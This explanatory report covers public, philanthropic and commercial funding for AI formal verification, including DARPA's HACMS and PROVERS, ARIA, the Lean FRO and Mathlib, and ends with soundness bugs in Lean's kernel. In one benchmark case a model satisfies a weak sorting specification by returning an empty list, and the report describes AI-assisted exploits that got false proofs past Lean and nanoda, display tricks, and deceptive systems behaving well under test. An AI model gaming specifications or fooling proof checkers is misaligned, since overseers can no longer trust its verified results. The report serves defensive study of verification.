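# Public, philanthropic and commercial funding to accelerate AI formal verification

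## What is being funded, and why the order of arrival matters

Formal verification means proving with machine-checked mathematics that a program or hardware design meets a precisely stated requirement. Mathematicians use the same methods to check theorems. The idea is about as old as the computer, but few programmers use it because writing the proofs takes far more work than writing the programs. AI models can now do much of that work, and governments, donors and investors are paying to make them better at it. Funders include the US defence research agency DARPA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the donors behind the Lean Focused Research Organization and the AI for Math Fund, and investors in companies such as Harmonic and Axiom.

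Some funders want faster progress in mathematics, some want software that attackers cannot break into, and the investors want a return. Some also hope that it will be possible to prove systems safe before AI becomes dangerous in ways that proofs could guard against. Judging that hope requires understanding what a proof about a program does and does not establish, which a very small program can illustrate.

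### A sorting function and its specification

A sorting function takes a list of numbers and returns them in order, so 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. *Djinnlang* (2026), which describes a programming language built around specifications, calls sorting the canonical example for any such language. Programmers usually test a sorting function by running it on some lists and checking the results. These tests don't show whether the function works on all the other lists, and there are too many to try. Ten 32-bit integers can form 2^320 different lists, a number with 97 digits.

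A proof starts from a specification, the precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. For sorting it has two conditions, which must hold for every input list:

- Ordered: each number in the output is less than or equal to the one after it.
- Same elements: every number occurs in the output exactly as often as in the input.

Insertion sort, the simplest method, returns an empty list unchanged. Given a longer list, it sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, then inserts that number just before the first element that is not smaller. Suppose this works for all lists of length n, and consider any list of length n + 1. The rest has length n, so the function sorts it correctly. The insertion puts the first number after everything smaller and before everything else, so the output is ordered. It adds that number once and removes nothing, so the output has the same elements as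 the input. The method works for length 0, so it works for length 1, then length 2, and so on, for every list of every length.

Faster algorithms need longer proofs. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system in which language models write programs together with their proofs, and one of its examples is heapsort. The specification of the main function required the output to be an ordered permutation of the input and, redundantly, to have the same size. The verified program was about 2,000 lines long.

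If the specification leaves out "same elements", a program that always returns the empty list meets it, since an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. A proof that this useless program meets the specification would still be valid.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models thousands of specifications and asked for programs with proofs. One specification was meant to describe a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates, but it stated that a number is in the output exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the output. An empty output satisfies this condition, because both sides of the "exactly when" are then false for every number. The model returned the empty list and proved that this met the specification. A single ordinary test would have exposed the mistake. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample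 of successful solutions by hand and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from their originals.

### Why an untrusted AI can write the proof

A proof assistant is software that checks, step by step, definitions and proofs that people or AI models write as code. The most important one here is Lean, which dates from 2013 according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Its kernel is the small trusted program that accepts or rejects each proof. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says AI-written software calls for a kernel of a few thousand lines of code, with nothing outside it, including the AI, needing to be trusted.

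The design is older than language models. Lecture slides from the ITP School (2023) describe two versions of it. In the de Bruijn approach, the system outputs a proof that a simple, separate checker can certify. In the LCF approach, every rule reduces to primitive steps that a small logical kernel carries out. In both, the reliability of a large program depends on a small one. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) give this as the reason Lean suits AI. A model's guesses, repeated failures and attempts to cheat don't matter as long as the kernel rejects every wrong proof.

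In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2022) imagined a contractor who is paid for a verified operating system, cuts corners, and hides it by tampering with how the proof assistant displays formulas. Paulson thought that building proof assistants to withstand such an opponent "smacks of paranoia". But the current Lean Language Reference, in *Validating a Lean Proof*, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones and recommends a tool named comparator for them. A person writes the statement to be proved in a trusted file, and the AI submits its proof separately. Comparator builds the submission in a sealed-off environment and confirms that the two statements match exactly. At its strictest setting, it then runs the proof through several independently written kernels.

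Even so, kernels have bugs. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a July release note in the Lean Language Reference, reports a flaw that let a malicious program get any statement accepted, even a false one, and comparator did not stop it. An independent checker called nanoda did not share the flaw, but it had an unrelated bug, and an attacker could exploit both with a single proof. So a small kernel greatly reduces the amount of code that people have to trust, but they still have to trust some. More independent checkers would reduce the risk further, but they need funding.

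More kernels would not have caught the empty list. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but a person still has to judge whether it is the right statement. This is the weak point of autoformalization, in which AI translates ordinary mathematical or technical language into a proof assistant's language. Bursuc and colleagues used it to turn documentation and programming exercises into specifications. The kernel cannot check the translation against the original, because the original is in English.

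New proofs also need existing results to build on. Mathlib, the large community library of mathematics written in Lean, supplies them, so a new proof can cite a known fact about prime numbers or matrices instead of proving it again. De Moura counts over 200,000 theorems and 750 contributors, and *Asking the Right Question* (2026), a Stanford post, puts the library's length at more than 1.6 million lines.

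### The four parts of verification capability

"Better at formal verification" can therefore mean several things, and funding one may do little for the others. The table divides verification capability, the ability to produce verified results, into four parts.

| Part | What it includes | In the sorting example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding proofs | AI that produces proofs the kernel accepts | The argument from length n to length n + 1 |
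| Formalizing statements and specifications | Turning an intention into a precise statement, and checking that it says what people meant | Noticing that "same elements" is missing |
| Tools and libraries | Proof assistants, independent checkers, Mathlib | The kernel, and a ready-made definition of "permutation" |
| Use in real systems | Verified code that people run, and keep verified as it changes | A sorting routine that ships with its proof |

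AI models have improved very quickly at finding proofs. On a set of 782 verification tasks, the best single model in June 2024 solved 68%, and Bursuc and colleagues reached 89%, also with a single model, a little over a year later. But Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for an ARIA programme, that as proof search grows, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans must audit. Some real systems use formal verification, but adoption is patchy. Amazon's cloud division has verified Cedar, its language for access permissions, in Lean, and Microsoft is using Lean on its cryptographic library SymCrypt.

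De Moura thinks the bottleneck has already moved from finding proofs to tools, or what he calls "platform readiness". His evidence is an experiment in which Claude, a general-purpose model with no special training for theorem proving, rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean with minimal human guidance. Claude then proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. But de Moura builds the platform, and one library with a clean public standard is thin evidence for his view. The theorem also illustrates the specification problem, because it covers only data smaller than one gibibyte and would still be true of a "compressor" that never made anything smaller.

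### Differential development

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the world probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can affect how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. His main example was nanotechnology, where he thought defence systems should be deployed before many independent powers had offensive capabilities.

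Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into advice for research funders and regulators. They consider which technologies across a whole portfolio to delay and which to advance, and sort those worth advancing into defensive, safety and substitute technologies. Verification could plausibly be a defensive or a safety technology. A verified cryptographic library defends against attackers who use AI, while a proof about an AI system's own behaviour would make that system safer. The approach requires that people can foresee a technology's effects and can change its timing, both of which the paper finds "sometimes viable". The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renamed the idea and kept both conditions.

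Bostrom remarks that developments that advance offence and defence equally are, in general, neutral for security. A model that reasons better about code may find both proofs and exploitable flaws more easily, so funding that only improves models' reasoning could leave the order of arrival unchanged. Specifications and libraries look harder to misuse, though I would not call them useless to an attacker.

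The most ambitious hope for formal verification is to apply it to AI systems themselves. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose giving an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They argue that testing alone cannot give such a guarantee, because testers can miss failures and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well during it. Verifying a sorting program requires no world model, since everything relevant happens inside the computer. An AI that runs a power grid does need one, and the definition requires the model to cover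 every future effect that bears on safety, which is much harder than proving something about a list. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme grew out of these ideas.

What would it mean, then, for verification to "arrive first"? Bostrom's wording suggests a test, because it compares defences that are *deployed* with attacks that are *widely available*. To apply it one has to name a class of systems, say the cryptographic libraries inside web browsers, and look for two dates:

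- The defence date is the day by which most users run a version with a machine-checked proof, against a specification that outside reviewers accept.
- The offence date is the day by which anyone can cheaply use an AI model to find and exploit the kind of flaw that the proof rules out.

Verification arrived first for that class of systems if the defence date is earlier. A record on a theorem-proving benchmark doesn't establish either date. The order can differ between classes, and offence seems to be ahead for ordinary software. In *Who Watches the Watchers*, a blog post from April 2026, kirancodes wrote that the cost of discovering security bugs is "collapsing". Most running software was never built to withstand that much scrutiny. Two measures in Ammann's plan help track the defence. Scope is the kinds of systems that people can model and verify, and scale is how close the verified results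 come to deployment. Judging whether earmarked funding can move the defence date also requires estimating when the defence would have arrived without the money.

### Four forms of funding

The money comes in four forms. The first is the agency programme, in which a director with public money sets a technical goal, divides it into areas and invites teams to bid for each. ARIA's programme is typical. It began in mid-2024, is due to end in late 2027, and pays for tooling in one technical area and applications in another. A director can change the programme's plans as the field develops, but the funding ends on a known date.

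A focused research organization (FRO) is a nonprofit start-up with a fixed term and one technical goal, set up to build a public good. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques, who developed the idea, explain in the Federation of American Scientists interview *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs* that the form suits projects that need more coordinated engineering than a university can offer and are not meant to make money for investors. One of their examples is "a verifiable programming language for expressing mathematics". In their original proposal, funders would commit five years of money at the start, after which the organization would close or turn into something else. That ending is awkward for a tool that thousands of other people depend on.

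A regranting fund collects money from one or more donors and passes it on as grants to many projects. It can reach small teams that a large donor would miss, and it lets each team decide how to do the work. The AI for Math Fund is the main example here.

Venture capitalists buy shares in the hope that they will rise in value, so they favour work that a company can sell or keep to itself. They can raise larger sums than most donors. Companies in this field nevertheless depend on public goods. Harmonic and Axiom both built their systems around Lean, which is free, and Marblestone says that software from FROs helped to create an AI-for-mathematics industry with companies worth over a billion dollars. Marblestone runs the parent organization of many FROs and has an interest in saying so. Still, if the description is right, investors are likely to pay readily for finding proofs and leave others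 to fund most of the work on libraries and specifications.

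## DARPA's programmes for verified software, from HACMS to PROVERS

DARPA was funding verified software well before language models could write proofs. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) ran from 2012 to 2017, long enough ago to judge its results, and ARIA later used it as the model for its Safeguarded AI programme. The premise of HACMS, as Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) explain in *The HACMS program*, was that vehicle software built with formal methods would lack many of the bugs that hackers exploit, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

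The programme had three 18-month phases. Neither Fisher and colleagues nor *HACMS*, a case study on DARPA's website, gives a budget, so readers can compare the results with the time and labour involved but not with the cost.

### Rebuilding a quadcopter and a helicopter

The programme's air team developed its tools on a hobbyist quadcopter, whose code was open to every researcher in HACMS. Boeing's engineers then applied the tools to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots.

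Two existing pieces of verified software gave DARPA confidence that the programme could succeed. One was seL4, a microkernel, the core part of an operating system that has to run with full privileges (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). Researchers at NICTA, an Australian centre, had proved that its C code does what its specification says. The other was CompCert, a compiler by Xavier Leroy at the French institute INRIA, with a proof that the assembly code it produces behaves like the original C program.

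The quadcopter's software was a single block with no security, so an attacker who broke into any part controlled all of it. The team installed a faster processor, divided the software into separate tasks and replaced them one by one. The company Galois created Ivory, a language that allows only memory-safe code, and used it to rewrite the flight control and the radio link. DARPA says about 80,000 of 100,000 lines were rewritten.

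The team then proved that the whole system is memory-safe, drops every message that is malformed or unauthenticated, and eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. These proofs fall far short of showing that the quadcopter flies correctly.

In the second phase the team added a computer for communications and flight plans, and ran seL4 on it with two partitions. One held the security-critical code, and the other held Linux and some camera software that nobody had verified, because designers can rarely replace everything on a real vehicle. The seL4 team had proved that the microkernel can keep partitions from interfering with each other. Boeing set up the Little Bird in a similar way.

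### What the attackers could and could not do

Draper Laboratory led the red team, the group that DARPA paid to attack the vehicles. The team had the source code, the design documents and six weeks for each assessment. It had no physical access to the vehicles, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct.

Before the rebuild, the attackers took over the quadcopter in flight. They told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. They could not break in after the first phase. After the second, DARPA gave them administrator rights inside the Linux partition, which let them run any code there. They destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was flying, but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. DARPA repeated the test on the Little Bird in flight, with two test pilots on board, and the attackers failed again.

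The partition tests are better evidence of the proofs' value than the first failed break-in. The rebuild added authentication to a machine that had none, and a competent redesign without proofs might also have kept the attackers out. In the partition tests, the attackers already had a foothold but could not get past the separation that the seL4 team had proved.

DARPA states that nobody has successfully hacked the system to this day. The red team's own final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is more qualified. Draper found "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but also vulnerabilities that remained at the end:

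- An aircraft crossed a geofence, a boundary it was supposed never to leave, and attackers could make a ground vehicle hit obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking badly. In both cases the specification did not match what people wanted.
- The radio links had weaknesses, many of them of a kind that the programme had ruled out of scope early on.
- Engineers who were not verification experts misused the tools and believed they had guarantees that they did not have.

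The two accounts are compatible if "hacked" means seizing control of the aircraft from outside. But the braking failure is another case of the empty-list problem, in a moving vehicle. DARPA's call for research proposals, *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), says that formal methods, "used judiciously", can eliminate virtually all exploitable vulnerabilities, though Draper's list suggests that using them judiciously is the hard part.

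### The cost of proof by hand

The seL4 proof shows how much labour this kind of assurance took when people wrote every step. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 7,500 lines of verified C code and 200,000 lines of proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant. The group estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years. Fisher and colleagues break down most of that labour: two person-years to design and write the microkernel, 11 to prove it correct, and nine to improve the tools.

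With 1,800 working hours in a year, the effort per line of code comes to:

- Length of proof: 200,000 ÷ 7,500, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code.
- Labour on the proof alone: 11 × 1,800 ÷ 7,500, or about 2.6 hours per line.
- Labour on the proof and the tools: 20 × 1,800 ÷ 7,500, or 4.8 hours per line.

The proof took more than five times as long as designing and writing the code. It later grew to 480,000 lines for about 10,000 lines of code, according to Fisher and colleagues, probably because the team had added proofs about access control, information flow and the compiled program.

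Other projects took less effort. The verified hypervisor certiKOS, at 2,000 lines, took about one person-year, or 0.9 hours per line. But most of these systems were research prototypes, and a microkernel is hard to verify because its correct behaviour takes many pages to state and its parts depend on one another, so the proof does not divide neatly. The CompCert compiler, by contrast, works in more than ten independent passes, each with its own proof.

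Full proofs for the quadcopter's 80,000 rewritten lines of code would have taken about 117 person-years at seL4's rate. The air team avoided most of that work by proving a few components thoroughly, using Ivory to guarantee weaker properties of the rest, and isolating what it could not verify.

### Why the methods spread slowly

Few people could do the work. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts worldwide, and the tools that gave the strongest guarantees required PhD-level training. They also advise against verifying existing code, because it is easier to write a program and its proof together. This is a problem for armed forces that depend on old software.

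Proofs also take work to maintain, because a proof covers only the version of the code it was written for. During the original project, the seL4 developers added a small, self-contained system call in a day and adjusted the proof in less than a week. Another change affected under 5% of the code but invalidated assumptions that proofs elsewhere relied on. Repairing those proofs took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

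AI is starting to reduce this labour, though *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) still describes proof development on seL4 as largely human-driven. The paper presents a model that writes whole seL4 proofs for Isabelle to check and explains each step so that people can repair them. In the system from *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), a fine-tuned model proposes one proof step at a time, a rule-based program corrects it, and Isabelle runs it. On one seL4 theorem, two general reasoning models identified where the problem came from but misapplied a specialized proof command. Systems like these could reduce the 2.6 hours per line, but they would help less with a wrong geofence.

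Demand for verified software was also weak. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military contracts would start to require proofs, so that contractors would build up the skills and reuse them in civilian products such as insulin pumps. They recognised that companies might not bother without such a requirement, because verification delays a product and society has rarely held software makers responsible for the damage their bugs cause.

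Nine years later the rule was still missing. *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a set of slides from the Pentagon's director for advanced computing and software, lists the lack of clear guidance that rewards adoption among the obstacles, along with scarce expertise and tools that are hard to fit into normal development. Shull also blames a "misconception" that formal methods are prohibitively expensive. Shull may well be right about lighter methods, but seL4's figures suggest that the sceptics had a point about full proofs written by hand.

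In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher credits HACMS with prompting a clause in the John McCain National Defense Authorization Act requiring the Defense Department to study the programme's methods. For the 2026 budget year, the Senate Armed Services Committee directed the department to write a strategy for moving DARPA's formal-methods research into production.

### PROVERS and the non-expert

DARPA (2023) announced Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS) to address the problems of expertise and upkeep. The 42-month programme has three phases and covers only software; DARPA funds AI for mathematics separately, through Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath). DARPA's *PROVERS* describes tools that reduce the work of repairing proofs after a change and guide ordinary software engineers towards designs that are easy to prove. Some teams build these tools and others apply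 them to military platforms. A red team attacks the results, and a separate federally funded research centre measures them. An earlier exploratory project, PEARLS, had shown that machine learning could help to write and maintain proofs.

Collins Aerospace leads one of the teams, INSPECTA. Trustworthy Systems' *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* lists Carnegie Mellon University, two Kansas universities and the companies DornerWorks and Proofcraft among the partners. In an early result, reported by Cofer (2025) in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, the team ran Collins's software for coordinating several drones, unmodified, in a virtual machine on seL4. The software completed a simulated surveillance mission on a real circuit board, but part of it ran in simulation elsewhere because it needs several processor cores, which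 seL4 did not yet fully support. As in HACMS, the team used verified software to isolate unverified code, which provides little evidence about whether non-experts can write proofs.

A later experiment, reported in *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to that question. It used a language model to turn English requirements into contracts, which state what a component may assume and what it must guarantee. The example was the Isolette, a temperature controller for an infant incubator. OpenAI's Codex, given only the requirement files, ran for more than 33 minutes and read about 19 million tokens without finishing any contracts.

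The team then supplied "meta-rules", reusable patterns drawn from worked examples. One meta-rule turns any sentence of the form "if this condition holds, the output shall be that value" into an assumption and a guarantee. The model writes a contract, and a verifier checks it and returns any errors to the model, which can retry a limited number of times. The team kept a rule only if enough of the resulting contracts passed within a fixed budget. With these rules, the system produced more than 40 contracts. In a second experiment, it took under 20 minutes to repair about 17 type errors in the controller's code and pass every verification check.

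This is encouraging, but the Isolette is a small textbook example that has been public since 2009. The demonstration videos used GPT-5.1 without the rules and GPT-5.2 with them, so the newer model may account for some of the improvement. As with any autoformalization, a person still has to check the contracts against the English. And the tool's own developers ran the experiment. A trial with engineers who have no training in formal methods would be a fairer test of DARPA's goal.

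### Pilot projects and levels of resilience

DARPA has since turned to the problem of adoption, because better tools do not create buyers by themselves. Under its *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, DARPA and the armed services jointly fund projects lasting about 24 months on military platforms already in use. Each project measures how much resilience the tools add, and how much money, time and expertise they take. DARPA will put the findings into a guide for other programmes. One project retrofits the Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper drone, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With Improving, Strengthening DoD Cybersecurity* (2025). An accompanying Accelerator gives seed money to toolmakers who team up with defence contractors for 18 months, with a red-team assessment before and after. Shull dates the Capstone projects from 2025 to 2028, so cost figures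 from ordinary military programmes are only now being collected, more than a decade after HACMS began.

In *Levels of Resilience through Formal Methods* (2026), DARPA asked for methods, tools and practices that give software different degrees of resilience, matched to its mission, cost and lifespan. This was a request for information, with responses due by 12 June, and such requests award no money. A week after DARPA posted it, Shull presented a draft five-level scale on which a programme could start cheaply and move up. Each level has a rough counterpart in HACMS.

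| Level | What the contractor delivers | Nearest counterpart in HACMS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An automatically extracted description of the system's architecture | The architecture models that the quadcopter team's tools generated |
| 2 | Descriptions of all valid inputs at every interface | The short list of messages the quadcopter accepts |
| 3 | A certificate of memory safety | The code written in Ivory |
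| 4 | Models, and proofs of stated properties | The proof that the quadcopter acts on every valid message |
| 5 | Full specifications of correct behaviour, with proofs of security against defined threats | seL4 |

With a scale like this, an official could write "level 3" into a contract without understanding the proofs, which is roughly what the buyers in 2017 could not do. But contractors might stop at the cheapest level that satisfies the contract.

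### What the public money bought

Within five years, HACMS produced a helicopter that withstood attack, partly because the Australian government had already funded the hardest proof. Researchers at Australia's NICTA finished that proof, the first for seL4, in 2009, three years before HACMS began. DARPA then paid to turn it into working aircraft software, and also funded open-source tools and collaborations between companies and universities that continue in PROVERS. Other funders seem unlikely to have paid for this at the time, when customers were not asking for proofs, so the case for additionality is fairly strong.

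The evidence for adoption is much weaker. Shull counts more than 20 successful transfers of DARPA's formal-methods technology to military acquisition programmes, but does not say how much of each system the proofs cover. The defence date requires a class of systems in which most users run verified software, and neither Shull nor DARPA names one. Moving that date would also have required changes to procurement rules, which DARPA does not write.

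## The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative

Most companies and laboratories that build AI provers rely on Lean, which is free. This gives them a head start, just as HACMS could move quickly because Australian researchers had already finished the seL4 proof. A small nonprofit, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), maintains Lean. The Mathlib Initiative pays people to help the volunteers who run Lean's mathematical library.

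### From a Microsoft project to a nonprofit

Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research. By 2023 it had helped the mathematician Peter Scholze check a proof that he compared to a thick jungle, but it still needed a lot of ordinary engineering to become faster and easier to use. *Convergent Research* (2023), a Sloan Foundation grant description, explains that the foundation had learned from experience that academic structures and incentives suit such work badly. The foundation therefore backed a focused research organization.

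According to Lean FRO's *About*, de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO in July 2023 inside Convergent Research, its parent organization, which Adam Marblestone runs. De Moura is its chief architect and also works for Amazon Web Services. According to Convergent Research's *Lean FRO*, the organization has a five-year mission, which would end in mid-2028, and aims to make Lean self-sustaining. The Sloan Foundation expected a nonprofit Lean Foundation to take over afterwards.

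The organization hired eleven people in its first year. In its review of that year, the Lean FRO admitted that it had struggled with Mathlib's efficiency and had responded too slowly to new users' problems. Use of Lean has still grown. By June 2026 the Lean FRO (2026) counted more than 250,000 installations of Lean's editor extension and over 9,000 GitHub repositories that depend on Lean.

### The donors and an estimate of the budget

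The largest gift with a published sum came from Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, in July 2025. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* reports that $5 million went to the Lean FRO to make Lean easier to use, and $5 million went to Mathlib to fund the creation of the Mathlib Initiative. XTX Markets is also the founding donor of the AI for Math Fund.

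Companies began to contribute in 2026. Harmonic, whose prover depends on Lean, announced a $300,000 gift in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*. In July, Amazon Science's *Amazon is investing in the Lean Focused Research Organization* announced the largest single donation in the FRO's history. It did not give the sum, which must be more than Gerko's $5 million.

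| Donor | Date | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | 2023 | $1,967,868 | Lean FRO |
| Simons Foundation International, Richard Merkin, Founders Pledge | First year | Not stated | Lean FRO |
| Alex Gerko | July 2025 | $5 million | Lean FRO |
| Alex Gerko | July 2025 | $5 million | Mathlib Initiative |
| Harmonic | February 2026 | $300,000 | Lean FRO |
| Amazon | July 2026 | Not stated, but over $5 million | Lean FRO |
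| XTX Markets | Autumn 2026 | Not stated | Lean FRO |

*The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Gerko's $5 million pays for a principal engineer and four senior engineers for three years. That averages about $1.7 million a year.

- Cost per engineer: $5 million ÷ (5 × 3), or about $333,000 a year.
- The eleven people hired in the first year: 11 × $333,000, or about $3.7 million a year.
- Those eleven and Gerko's five: 16 × $333,000, or about $5.3 million a year.

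The figure for 2026 could plausibly be between $4 million and $7 million, because the team may have grown or shrunk since 2024 and some of Gerko's money may pay for things other than salaries. At these rates, the original team of eleven would have cost somewhat under $11 million over three years. Sloan's grant would cover about a fifth of that, so donors whose contributions are not stated probably paid for most of Lean's early development.

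### What the money buys

Some of it makes Lean faster. People leave out many details when they write Lean, and a part of the program called the elaborator fills them in so that the kernel has a complete proof to check. De Moura lists six releases that each reduced the work of building Mathlib by between 2% and 10%, for a combined reduction of about 21%. The biggest improvement, 8.1%, came from an outside contributor, Jovan Gerbscheid. The memory needed to open all of Mathlib fell from six gigabytes to three. These improvements matter to AI companies, whose models may submit millions of attempted proofs.

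The Lean FRO also writes tactics, commands that find parts of a proof automatically. Its main one, `grind`, collects the known facts, works out what follows from them and merges expressions that must be equal, while specialized solvers handle arithmetic. The Lean FRO gives this example on its front page, where x and y are whole numbers:

- 11x + 13y lies between 27 and 45.
- 7x − 9y lies between −10 and 4.

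No whole numbers satisfy both conditions, and `grind` proves it in one step. The fractional values x = y = 1.5 do satisfy both, so a method that ignores the difference between whole numbers and fractions would find no contradiction. By January 2026, Mathlib used `grind` more than 2,800 times.

Another tactic, `bv_decide`, proves facts about the fixed-length binary numbers that processors use. It translates a statement into a large formula of true-or-false variables, one per bit, and passes the formula to an outside solver. The solver returns a certificate, and a checker verified in Lean checks it, so nobody has to trust the solver. De Moura reports that `bv_decide` solves 96% of a standard set of such problems, compared with 99% for the best unverified program.

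For software, the team is building a verification-condition generator. Given a program and its specification, it lists logical statements that together imply that the program meets the specification. For the sorting function, one statement would be that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves it ordered. `grind` or an AI model can then try to prove each statement. Other groups' tools build on the same foundations, including Aeneas, which translates Rust programs into Lean. Microsoft uses Aeneas on SymCrypt.

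AI agents increasingly write proofs, and `lean-beam` is the Lean FRO's interface for them. A preview is available, and the Lean FRO plans to ship `lean-beam` with Lean by February 2027 because customers asked for that. The team also plans to write error messages that work as well for agents as for people.

The Mathlib Initiative pays for the review of contributions to Mathlib. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, but reviewers must still judge whether the definitions are right and general enough for others to build on. In late 2025, about 300 contributions were waiting for review, typically for around two weeks, and the Initiative called this queue the main constraint on the library's growth. It planned to pay a team of research mathematicians who, by September 2026, would respond to 90% of submissions within a week.

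The funding raised a question about control. In the public chat archived as *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion* (Massot, 2025), Johan Commelin explained that the volunteer maintainers keep decision-making power. Chris Hughes replied that many people would miss the distinction because the Initiative would be the only legal entity with Mathlib in its name. Patrick Massot stressed that the community needed the organizations behind these projects because nobody in it was competent or willing to handle payroll and contracts.

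### How a false proof passed the kernel

A soundness bug is an error that lets a kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Any other statement can then be proved from the false one, so an accepted proof no longer shows that a theorem is true. For example, if a kernel accepts 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by n gives 0 = n for every n, which proves that all numbers are equal.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. This has held for every number tried, but nobody has proved it for all of them. Lean accepted the disproof, and three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced this to a kernel bug, which he reported as issue #14576. The developers pushed a fix within an hour and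 then published a postmortem. A forum user, skybrian, posted long extracts from it in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The bug concerned types that contain themselves inside another type. For example, a tree can be a label together with a list of smaller trees. To check such a definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, here a special-purpose "list of trees". Some container types take a parameter that does not appear in their contents. The kernel dropped that parameter when it generated the auxiliary type, so it never checked what the user had put there. Kumar's proof put a meaningless expression in this position and derived a contradiction from it. In ordinary Lean code, another part of Lean would have checked the expression first, so the proof had to include a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

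The disproof also passed a week-old version of the independent checker nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the neglected position, but it failed to verify a type name elsewhere, and this second bug let the hidden expression through. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug shortly before. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report. Another kernel, lean4lean, had the original bug because its code for such definitions was ported from the official kernel.

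De Moura had argued in January that if several kernels accept a proof, a bug that affects all of them is very unlikely. That is true of accidental errors. If two unrelated kernels each have a 1 in 100 chance of accepting a wrong proof, the chance that both accept it is 1 in 10,000. But an attacker can use a different bug in each kernel, and an AI model that can find one can probably find the other. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the two bugs surfaced together because models had become good enough to find them.

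More bugs followed, which supports Breitner's explanation. Patrick Hulin had already found one that July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), though it did not affect people who used comparator. The August release notes, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), describe two others that did lead to proofs of false statements:

- The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal never gives a wrong "yes", but it sometimes fails to recognize a correct one. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions that it had found equal, so its answers came to depend on the order of the questions. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found this with internal models, and an OpenAI agent turned it into two exploits. Nanoda rejected both.
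- In certain cases the kernel failed to recognize that an expression was malformed, and treated it as ordinary data. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof as well.

Openwall (2026), which publishes security notices, quotes de Moura's reaction to the Collatz case: "This is going to keep happening." Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post critical of the episode, acknowledges that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle, another proof assistant. So far the people who found Lean's bugs have mostly been friendly, and the developers have fixed the bugs quickly.

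### Rechecking a proof

Some tricks do not involve the kernel. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) showed that Lean would accept a proof of 1 + 0 = 0 if the file first redefined the plus sign to mean multiplication. The proof was valid, since 1 × 0 is 0, but a reader who saw only the theorem would be misled. In September 2026, Trail of Bits exploited a flaw in the function that extracts parts of a text, making Lean display check marks beside a nonsensical proof (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*).

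The Lean FRO launched comparator in June 2026 partly for such cases. Comparator should catch Rute's trick when it checks the submitted statement against the trusted one, because the plus sign in the trusted file still means addition. It also confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and exports the proof in a plain format so that any other kernel can recheck it.

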